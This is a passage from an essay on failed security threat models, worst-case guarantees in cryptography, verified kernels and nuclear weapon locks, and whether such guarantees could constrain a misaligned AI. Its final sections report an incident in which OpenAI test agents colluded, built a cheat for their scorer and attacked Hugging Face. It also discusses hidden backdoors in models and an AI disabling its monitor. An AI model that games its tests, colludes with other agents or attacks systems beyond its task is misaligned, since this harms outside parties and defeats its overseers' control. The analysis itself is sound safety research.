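In the paper that followed in 1996, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher showed that timing could reveal the entire key. He acknowledged that people already knew timing could leak information, but it had seemed intuitive that it would reveal very little, such as how many of the key's bits were ones.

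In two widely used systems, RSA and Diffie-Hellman, the computer raises a number from the message to a secret power. A simple program works through the bits of that power one at a time and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. Some multiplications take slightly longer than others, depending on the numbers. An attacker who knows the messages and the program can work out which messages would make the extra multiplication slow. If the computer also takes longer overall on those messages, the bit is probably 1, and the attacker can move on to the next bit.

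Each guess changes the spread of the total times only slightly. Suppose 127 steps remain, and each adds one unit of variance, a measure of that spread. If the attacker guesses a step correctly and subtracts its time from every measurement, 126 units remain. A wrong guess subtracts an unrelated time, which raises the variance to 128. With 250 measurements from an ordinary PC of the era, Kocher could pick the correct guess about 88 percent of the time. After a wrong guess, later guesses stop reducing the variance, so the attacker knows to go back.

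Adding random delays doesn't help much, because an attacker can average them out. In Kocher's example, an attacker who needed 1,000 measurements would need ten million after the defender added delays a hundred times as variable as the original times. Few attackers could collect that many, but cryptographers want a much larger margin. Kocher preferred "blinding", in which the computer multiplies each message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which numbers the computer is working on, so can't predict how long the calculation will take.

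Blinding requires only a few extra multiplications, and David Chaum had described the basic technique in the early 1980s for a different purpose. The fix had therefore been available for more than a decade before anyone outside the intelligence agencies is known to have needed it. Nobody has shown that attackers used timing to steal keys before 1995, but an eavesdropper who did so would have left no evidence.

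Kocher ended by warning more broadly that engineers should study "any channel which can carry information from a secure area to the outside". His list of sources of timing differences included the cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps data it has used recently.

### Twenty-two years' notice

In January 2018, Kocher and other researchers announced that attackers could use the cache to read other programs' secrets on most of the world's computers.

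When a modern processor's next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived from slow memory, it guesses the value, carries on, and discards the work if the guess was wrong. Designers made sure that a wrong guess never changed a program's results, but the processor didn't undo the changes to its cache. Because the results were unaffected, people had "previously assumed" that such errors had no effect on security, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Spectre Attacks*.

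Suppose a program keeps a list of 16 public values and checks that every request is for one of them. An attacker makes many valid requests, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, and then asks for item 5,000, which is outside the list and happens to be one byte of a password. While the check is still running, the processor fetches that byte and uses it to choose which of 256 entries in a second table to read. The check then fails and the processor discards its work, but the entry it read stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries. The fastest read reveals the byte, and the attacker repeats the process for the next one.

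The program in this example has no bug. Its author, like almost every programmer, relied on the processor to do nothing of consequence before the check had finished. A related flaw, Meltdown, let an ordinary program read memory that belonged to the operating system. The discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, says Meltdown potentially affected nearly every Intel processor since 1995, although they had tested only those from 2011 onwards. Cloud companies had been running different customers' programs on the same machines and relying on the hardware to keep those programs apart.

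Three teams discovered Meltdown independently, and two people discovered Spectre. Earlier research on caches had probably made both flaws easier to find, which makes it more likely that someone else found them first and kept them secret. The discoverers said they didn't know whether anyone had used the flaws, because an attack leaves no trace in ordinary logs.

The researchers warned the processor makers privately, and software fixes for Meltdown soon followed. Spectre was harder to exploit but also harder to fix, and Kocher and colleagues thought a sound solution would require new processor designs. Schneier (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, wrote "I think we got lucky", and expected worse flaws to follow. He noted that small processors without the performance tricks that these attacks exploit were unaffected. A company could have kept its most valuable keys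 on one of those processors, but they were far too slow for most other work.

### Past the guards in a laptop bag

Iran guarded its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and kept the plant's control systems off the internet, an arrangement called an air gap. The creators of Stuxnet got past both defenses by infecting laptops and USB sticks that the plant's contractors carried inside and plugged in. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) says that industrial security specialists had discussed malicious insiders for years, but that insiders who unknowingly helped an attacker were "completely off the radar".

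The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast and are fragile. An early version of Stuxnet closed valves to raise the pressure inside them while replaying 21 seconds of normal sensor readings to the control room in a loop. A version from 2009 sped the centrifuges up from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop. Langner points out that staff should have been able to hear the speed changes if they had taken off their ear protection.

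Somebody submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports signs that development of this version began as early as November 2005. The later version contained four zero-day exploits and spread much more aggressively, which made it easier to notice. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian company, came across it in 2010, and researchers then recognised the earlier version.

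Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought Stuxnet could have been responsible, though that centrifuge model often broke anyway. Iran had therefore built a system to isolate failed centrifuges and kept a large stock of spares. In the summer of 2010 it had about 4,000 centrifuges running and 5,000 in reserve. According to a later report quoted by the Iran Times, Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not interrupt the build-up of enriched uranium.

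Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but chose to wear them out gradually so that Iran's engineers would doubt their own competence.

### An update from a supplier

The software company SolarWinds made Orion, a program that many American agencies used to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The intruders later hid malicious code in Orion's updates, and GAO says nearly 18,000 customers received it.

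The updates carried SolarWinds's digital signature, which proves that a file comes from the company and that nobody has altered it since the company signed it. Customers took this to mean that the file was safe, though they had some reason to doubt this after NotPetya, which had also arrived in a supplier's update.

FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, detected the intrusion in November 2020 after someone registered a second phone to an employee's login account. By then, the Russians had been at work for almost two years. Senator Mark Warner complained that no one had detected the intrusion before FireEye, even with the government's multibillion-dollar cyber defences (The Washington Times, 2021).

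The intruders used only a small part of their access. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* gives the company's estimate that they went on to hack fewer than 100 of the 18,000 customers who received the code. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. Spies have good reasons to ignore most of the networks they can enter, since each extra intrusion increases the risk of discovery. An attacker who wanted to wreck computers, as NotPetya's creators did, might have used the same update against all 18,000.

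Six months after the discovery, agencies were still removing the intruders, according to a statement from the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). The committee's chairwoman worried that some intruders might still have undetected access.

### Half a second

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most Linux systems. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, then complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer.

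In February 2024, after more than two years of mostly genuine work, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door. On some systems, the back door let anyone with a particular secret key take control through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public source code, where reviewers were more likely to look.

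Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was testing a database when he noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. Freund found the back door through timing, which Kocher had shown attackers could use to learn a computer's secrets. Most of the affected Linux systems were test versions, so few organisations had installed the back door on important machines.

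Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The companies that relied on XZ had trusted its maintainers and misjudged how valuable the program was to an attacker. Millions of computers would eventually have installed it, which could easily justify two years of Jia Tan's work, even though a file compressor looks like a poor target because it holds no money or secrets.

### Two computers with the same wrong answer

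In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described a sabotage program called fast16 that dates from 2005. According to The Hacker News (2026), it tampers with high-precision calculation software to make the results slightly wrong, and it spreads through a whole facility. An engineer who doubted a result might repeat the calculation on another computer there and get the same wrong answer. The second computer has the same weakness as the clinic's extra file copies.

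Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, says the malware was almost certainly made by a state, probably the United States, and was deployed against Iran. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* is more cautious about who made it, and notes that the name "fast16" appeared in a leak of NSA hacking tools. The leak was in 2017, so outsiders knew the name for nine years before anyone published a description of the program. The victims may have noticed something earlier and kept it to themselves. It is still unclear how much harm the malware did.

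### What the record leaves out

We can infer little from these failures about how often threat models fail. Seven famous cases in fifty years might come from a thousand threat models or from ten million, and nobody counts the ones that worked. People also remember cases because they are dramatic. Intelligence services were behind at least four of the seven, whereas the criminal who broke into 600 firewalls in early 2026 only had to exploit weak passwords, which are on every engineer's list of threats.

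Timing attacks, Spectre and Meltdown prove that an assumption was false, but they differ from the other examples because researchers found them and no victim is known.

Undiscovered attacks are missing from the record, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten secret campaigns begin every year, and each has a 5 percent chance of discovery in any given year. After 20 years, investigators will have found about 78 of the 200, and those 78 will have lasted about six years on average before discovery. People may take six years as typical, but the true average is 20 years, because the six-year figure leaves out the campaigns that are still running. The real discovery rate is unknown, but some attacks are certainly missing from the record. McDonald and colleagues write that other versions of Stuxnet are known to exist and that nobody has ever recovered them.

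The cases show that an assumption can be wrong for decades while thousands of experts rely on it. Processor designers and the cryptographers of the 1980s were not careless. A long period without a known attack is therefore weak evidence that an assumption is true, especially when an attack would leave no trace.

### Would fewer assumptions have helped?

With hindsight, it is easy to find a measure that would probably have stopped each attack.

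| Case | Main mistake | Unnoticed for | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters | Underestimating Soviet engineers | About 8 years | Shipping them in diplomatic pouches |
| Timing attacks | Overlooking a channel | About 19 years | Blinding |
| Spectre and Meltdown | Overlooking a channel | About 22 years | Keeping secrets on separate, simpler processors |
| Stuxnet | Trusting contractors' equipment | At least 2½ years | Laptops that never leave the plant |
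| SolarWinds | Trusting a supplier | Almost 2 years | Blocking Orion's outgoing connections |
| XZ Utils | Trusting a maintainer, and undervaluing the target | 5 weeks after release | Building the program from its public source code |
| fast16 | Trusting machines on one network to check each other | About 21 years | Repeating calculations on an isolated computer |

Each of these measures removes an assumption, and most were affordable, at least for the most valuable systems. This is good evidence for the advice that Yudkowsky's Coral gives, but it is weaker than it looks because the table lists only the assumptions that failed. The Moscow embassy needed 250 typewriters and also had teleprinters, copiers, computers and telephones, all in a building that depended on the Soviets for electricity. Someone trying in 1976 to remove every assumption about all of these would have had trouble knowing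 where to start.

A general warning may not help much either. In 1996, Kocher told engineers to study every channel out of a secure area, and he mentioned the cache. Researchers spent much of the next two decades studying how caches leak secrets, but almost no one expected that the processor's discarded guesses could leak them too.

Some of the measures work even if nobody foresaw the attack. A sealed pouch protects a typewriter against any kind of tampering in transit, whereas blinding helps only an engineer who has thought of timing attacks. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that blocking outgoing connections would have neutralised the malicious code in Orion, though it doubted that every agency could work that way. An engineer who assumes breach would restrict those connections without suspecting SolarWinds. Measures like these seem the best protection against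 attacks that nobody has listed, and their main drawback is that they interfere with ordinary work.

In all seven cases, people ended up relying on detection and repair. Famous failures were bound to show this pattern, because attacks prevented in advance don't become famous failures. But the record of detection is not reassuring, since the discoveries depended on an ally's tip, curious researchers, an obscure antivirus company, a victim that happened to sell security, and an engineer who was bothered by a half-second delay. Repair also came too late to protect anything the attackers had already read.

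Defenders had time to make these discoveries partly because the attackers wanted to stay hidden. The Soviets switched off their bugs during inspections, Stuxnet's creators spared most of the centrifuges, and the Russians ignored more than 99 percent of the networks that the SolarWinds compromise had opened to them. This restraint limited the damage for years before anyone detected the attacks, but it depended on the attackers' goals, which the defenders did not control.

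## Where does security demand something close to a worst-case guarantee?

In a few parts of security, engineers want guarantees that hold whatever an attacker tries, including attacks nobody foresaw. They include cryptographers, developers of some very small operating systems and designers of nuclear weapons. Their guarantees still depend on assumptions, but few enough to write down.

### A game with a coin toss

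In 1982 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a way to define secure encryption without listing attacks. Modern versions of their definition are written as a security game. A referee picks a secret key, and the attacker may ask the referee to encrypt any messages it likes. The attacker then submits two messages of equal length, such as "advance" and "retreat". The referee tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the result, and the attacker has to guess which message was encrypted.

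The attacker writes two messages, sees one of them encrypted, and must guess which one it is. Blind guessing wins half the time, and the encryption is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better. This test favors the attacker, who has only one bit left to discover. An attacker who fails it will learn nothing useful about a message they have never seen, except perhaps its length.

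To show that a scheme meets the definition, cryptographers use a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who wins the game could also solve another problem believed to be hard. They can't show it by trying out attacks, because the definition covers attacks that nobody has invented.

One simple cipher stretches a short key into a long stream of random-looking bits and flips each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. If the stream were truly random, a single encrypted message would be equally random whichever text the referee chose, so an attacker who saw only that message would guess correctly exactly 50 percent of the time.

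Suppose an attacker wins 60 percent of the time against the real cipher. Someone could use that attacker to test whether a stream came from the generator or from a truly random source. They would act as the referee, encrypt one of the attacker's two messages with the stream, and see whether the attacker guessed correctly. After a few hundred rounds with fresh streams from the same source, a score near 60 percent would point to the generator and a score near 50 percent to true randomness. So if nobody can tell the generator's output from random bits, nobody can win the game noticeably more than half the time.

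The proof does not depend on how the attacker works, so the attacker could be a mathematician, a criminal's program or an AI that nobody has built yet. The proof covers every strategy that stays within the rules of the game and the limit on computation.

The rules of this game exclude many real attacks. The attacker cannot time the computer, as Kocher's could, or bribe the referee. If the bits are truly random, the cipher is a one-time pad, which Shannon proved secure even against unlimited computation, as long as nobody reuses the bits. During the Second World War, Soviet printers duplicated thousands of pages of key, which let American codebreakers eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 messages.

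### Ten trillion years

Most ciphers use short keys, so in principle an attacker can try every possible key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe, and finding the right one would take half that on average. This speed is generous to the attacker, because the fastest supercomputers do roughly 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second and testing a key takes many operations.

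An attacker a million times faster would still need about 11 million years, and the defender could cancel that speedup by adding 20 bits to the key. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and takes the defender almost no extra effort, whereas the online shop got less protection from each extra dollar it spent on security.

This calculation applies only to an attacker who tries keys one after another. A cleverer attacker might find a shortcut, and nobody has proved that shortcuts don't exist. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. Cryptographers therefore make a hardness assumption, meaning that they pick a problem, try for years to solve it quickly, and treat their failure as evidence that attackers will fail too. The assumption is partly a guess about how clever attackers are, and until recently all the evidence for it came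 from human attempts to solve such problems.

### HAWK

A large quantum computer could do certain calculations fast enough to break much of the public-key cryptography that protects the internet. NIST has chosen replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical lattice problem, learning with errors (LWE), is to find a list of secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. The errors make this hard, because school algebra could solve exact equations.

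Another reduction, by Oded Regev, gives a strong reason to trust LWE. It shows that a fast quantum algorithm for LWE would also solve two older problems for every lattice of a given dimension, including the hardest ones. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) applied this reduction to a claimed algorithm of that kind, but Chen withdrew the claim because of an error. Lattices without any pattern need large keys, however, so NIST's standards use structured lattices, which repeat an algebraic pattern that saves space but might also help an attacker.

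AI began to test these assumptions in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic estimates that the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, recovering a key would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. The estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out.

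HAWK had been open to attack since 2022. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, it was withdrawn 17 hours after the attack became public, though its designers had known since June. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so NIST's long public competition worked as intended, but it is less comforting that two rounds of expert review had missed the attack.

The same researchers improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. AES scrambles its input in repeated rounds, and its designers included more rounds than any known attack could break, so the full cipher was unaffected.

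A cryptographic design can be insecure even when the problem it rests on is hard to solve. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to generate many possible attacks and kept only those that passed exact tests. Eight published designs failed at their own stated settings or claims. In one electronic voting scheme, a voter under threat could no longer hide how they had voted. Every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on", so none of the attacks required solving the underlying problem.

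### A galactic attack

On 30 November, Anthropic published the most serious result so far, a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices like those ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Two weeks earlier, it had shared the work with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers.

The algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial in n, a measure of the size of the repeating pattern. Cryptographers had expected attacks to take exponential time. For example, an exponential-time attack might take 2ⁿ steps, while a quasi-polynomial one might take n raised to the power log₂ n.

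| n | Exponential, 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁸¹ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

In the last column, doubling n adds much less protection than a designer would have hoped.

The table leaves out the lattice's rank, which is the number of structured pieces that the designer puts together. The number of operations the attack needs also grows extremely fast with rank, which makes the real attack useless today. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. Larger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA get their extra strength from a higher rank, with n fixed at 256, so their scaling doesn't favor the new attack.

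The panel concluded that the standards remain valid and that organisations should continue switching to them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because hurriedly changing keys or algorithms is more likely to expose their data than the attack is. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

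This is good evidence about the published attack, but weaker evidence about the next one. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose comments appear in Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the computing resources needed for higher rank. Anthropic said its results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

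A second line of attack began in October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a certain logic problem always needs exponential time. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to work out what this implies for some structured lattices. The resulting attacks need no quantum computer, but they beat exponential time only at astronomical problem sizes.

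Before the November paper came out, a cryptocurrency executive posted a hash of its title so he could later prove he had known it. Tsai quotes Aaronson's account of how Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The hash function worked as designed, but a title is much easier to guess than a random key.

### The discovery nobody will describe

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography immediately. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind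 US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the faster switch.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found few clues about the discovery in the NSA's guidance. The NSA tells operators to remove several common methods that the government has never approved for these networks, but does not describe any of them as broken. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ruled out Anthropic's lattice work as the explanation, telling reporters that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer, and outsiders can't yet check any of these claims.

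The hurry makes sense even without an immediate threat. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and no software update will protect a message they have already copied. American agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until 2035 to finish the migration.

Cryptographers are also preparing for their hardness assumptions to fail, even though their field has the strongest guarantees in security. Their reductions cover every attack strategy but don't establish how long the underlying problem will stay hard. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different kinds of mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends crypto agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting operations.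 Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that this agility has become the real measure of readiness.

### 8,700 lines of C

Software engineers can get a different kind of guarantee by proving that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian laboratory NICTA announced a proof covering its 8,700 lines of C code.

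They wrote a precise mathematical description of what the kernel should do in every situation, then proved, with a computer checking each step, that the C code never does anything else. No input can therefore crash the kernel or make it overwrite the wrong memory, so nobody needs to search for those kinds of bad inputs among Coral's googol. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces the access rules its users set, and that the compiled program, which the processor runs, matches the C code.

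The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including roughly nine spent on reusable tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two. While working on the proof, the team found 144 defects in the C code that ordinary testing had missed.

Klein and colleagues state that their proofs assume the processor behaves as its manual describes, the kernel's start-up code and a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly are correct, and attached devices don't write to memory on their own. Spectre and Meltdown showed that the first assumption can fail. The proofs also don't rule out leaks through timing or errors in the specification, which a kernel that meets the specification would reproduce.

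The design has withstood at least one hard test. In a project funded by DARPA, the American military research agency, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional attackers full control of the part of its computer that ran the camera. The attackers could not reach the flight controls from there.

Proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, not counting work on reusable tools. At that rate, proving Linux's roughly 40 million lines correct would take about 50,000 person-years. The NSA and its partners note that the latest AI models can solve previously unsolved problems in mathematics, so AI will probably greatly reduce this work. Someone would still have to decide what all 40 million lines are supposed to do and write it down precisely.

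### Grades that hardly anyone wanted

Governments tried to create a market for this sort of assurance long before seL4. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for judging computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Grades ran from D, for systems that failed, up to A1. To earn an A1, a company had to write a formal specification of its design, prove that the design followed a mathematical model of the security rules, and search systematically for hidden channels that could leak information. It did not have to prove the code correct.

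Only a handful of products ever earned an A1 rating. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s building a program to the A1 standard that let several operating systems share a computer securely, but cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales. Most government buyers needed only a C2 rating, two grades above the bottom, and the official slogan was "C2 by '92".

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s. It has seven assurance levels, and the top one, EAL7, requires a formally verified design. According to the scheme, EAL4 is probably the highest level that a company could afford to reach with an existing product. Microsoft got an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000, but the requirements were meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which few networks connected to the internet have.

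Companies had good commercial reasons to stop there. An evaluation at the higher levels could take years, and customers preferred new features. A certificate also covers only one version of a product, so it doesn't cover the version a company releases to fix a flaw. This is a problem when attackers may exploit a new flaw within hours.

Some products did reach EAL7, including several data diodes, the one-way connections that RAND put in its data centre design. A data diode has a single function, and its designers can leave out the part that would send data back.

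### Always and never

American nuclear weapons have to detonate whenever the president orders it and at no other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", because a lock that prevents unauthorised use may also prevent authorised use.

Since 1968, the "never" requirement has had numerical limits. In normal conditions, each weapon may have at most a one in a billion chance of detonating by accident over its lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. Designers try to meet these limits by making weapons fail safely. A "strong link" keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is an essential part that breaks early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the strong link can fail.

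Those figures apply to accidents. Nobody can give a similar probability for a thief or a rebellious officer, so designers rely on use control to guard against people. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered American weapons in Europe to be fitted with permissive action links, locks that prevent a crew from arming a weapon without a code from higher command. Later models disable the weapon after a few wrong codes, a harsher version of the clinic's PIN lockout. A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, and the two officers in a missile bunker must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

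Practice has fallen well short of this standard. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such mechanisms, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch, which the Air Force later denied. Britain relied on its officers' discipline, and until 1998 the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs had no code, only a key like one for a bicycle lock.

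In August 2007, an American crew loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The locks on the warheads presumably worked throughout, but the tracking procedures relied on people to check the missiles, and several people in a row did not.

### Could a trained model qualify?

Engineers get closest to a worst-case guarantee when the thing they protect is small and they can say exactly what it must do. They are willing to put in the work for the guarantee when a failure would be very damaging and hard to repair.

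| | Size | What it must do | Why failure is hard to repair | What engineers still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | A short algorithm | Keep the attacker's guesses close to 50 percent | Nobody can recall a copied message | The problem is hard, and the key stays secret |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | Match its specification | Every program on the machine relies on it | The hardware works as described |
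| Nuclear weapon lock | A few components | Block arming without the code | The weapon may detonate | People follow the procedures |
| Large AI model | Up to trillions of learned numbers | Nobody can state it precisely | A misaligned model might prevent repair | Not known |

A large trained model could easily be as high-stakes and as hard to repair as the others, at least if Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure might be the last. But it is far larger than they are, and its lack of a specification sets it apart even more. Developers can train a model to be honest and to accept correction, but nobody has defined either goal in a form that a computer could check against the model's weights.

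Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks that perform narrow tasks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose networks had 300 neurons each. One property was that the system never reports that all is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property can be defined exactly in terms of distances, speeds and angles, but there is no comparable definition of "does not pursue goals its developers would reject."

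Cryptographic guarantees can also protect a hidden attacker from inspectors with limited computation. In 2022 Goldwasser, with Michael Kim and other colleagues, used a reduction to show that a dishonest trainer can hide a back door in a model so that nobody who only tests its answers can find any input on which it misbehaves, unless they can forge a digital signature. For some simple kinds of model, the back door stays hidden even from people who can read all the weights, assuming that a lattice problem is hard to solve. As long as the cryptography holds, no practical test can certify every possible model as safe, though this doesn't show that ordinary training produces such back doors.

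David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should prove limits on an AI's effects instead of on its goals. Developers would need a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a checker that accepts an action only if there is a proof that the action is safe enough. This seems feasible for a system that controls a chemical plant's valves. It is much harder for one that talks to people, because the model would have to include how people respond.

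The small parts around a model are more realistic candidates for such a guarantee. Developers could write short specifications for a kernel that confines the model, a hardware limit on how fast its weights can leave a building, and the mechanism that suspends it until a programmer has checked its work. With a kernel like seL4, they could prove that the model cannot open a network connection they have not granted, under the usual assumptions about the hardware. But they could not rule out that an operator who reads the model's output all day would be persuaded to grant one.

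## Which limits on human attackers would also hold for a misaligned AI?

A kernel with a correctness proof confines a program however clever it is. Most other defences rely on the attacker's limits, and a misaligned AI might share only some of them. Which ones it shares depends on the AI. Today's models are already very good at finding software flaws, but they run on their developers' machines and people have so far been able to stop them. A future system might be more capable than all the people and programs defending against it.

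The most detailed evidence about today's models comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### 1,200 agents on a message board

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It meant each agent to work alone. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to exploit in the required way. Some agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages.

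*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. Around 95 percent of the agents were instances of a single unreleased OpenAI model.

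The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They were trying to pass a test, which is a much smaller goal than the ones AI safety writers fear. But there were hundreds of them, they were capable attackers, and their developer would have rejected what they were pursuing. For most of the limits on human attackers, the agents' behaviour is therefore some evidence of whether the limit would also hold for a misaligned AI.

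### Money and skill

A criminal has to earn back the cost of an attack. This limit would not hold for a misaligned AI working inside a company, because it could use the company's computers to attack at a loss until someone noticed.

The AI still has only the computing power its developer provides, unless it can steal more. OpenAI's agents had a limited budget for each task, and some were close to using it up. Setting this limit gives the developer an advantage over a bank, which can't control a thief's budget. But hundreds of agents that share their work can get much further than one agent's budget would allow.

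Lack of skill kept the agents from getting around a check that they only imagined. They had a universal cheat for the test within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, but they didn't use it because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents spent days trying to get around it and had found no general solution by 13 July. Several crashed their own machines in the process.

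Defenders who rely on an attacker's mistakes can't control whom those mistakes harm. The agents' ignorance limited what they gained, but it didn't protect Hugging Face. If they had known that nobody was checking, they might have taken their passing scores and left the company alone.

This limit is also certain to weaken. A system more capable than its defenders would, by definition, no longer be short of skill.

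### Nowhere easier to go

A gang that finds one shop too well defended can rob another, because any shop's money will do. An AI that wanted money or computing power from any source might behave the same way, so a well-defended company could expect it to go elsewhere.

An AI that wanted to switch off its own monitor or prevent its retraining would have only one target. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues about their scorer, so they would not have switched to another company just because its defences were weaker. They did look for the easiest way in, starting with login details that somebody had left exposed on the internet, but a preference for easy routes doesn't protect a target the attacker has already settled on.

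An AI developer therefore gets little protection from the effect Florêncio and Herley described, in which careful users shield careless ones. The developer's situation is more like that of the clinic facing a former partner who wants one particular patient's file.

### Something to lose

People who might break into a network usually have a lot to lose. Suppose an attacker values success at 1 unit, loses L units if caught, and has a probability p of succeeding. The attack is worth trying if

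p > L / (1 + L)

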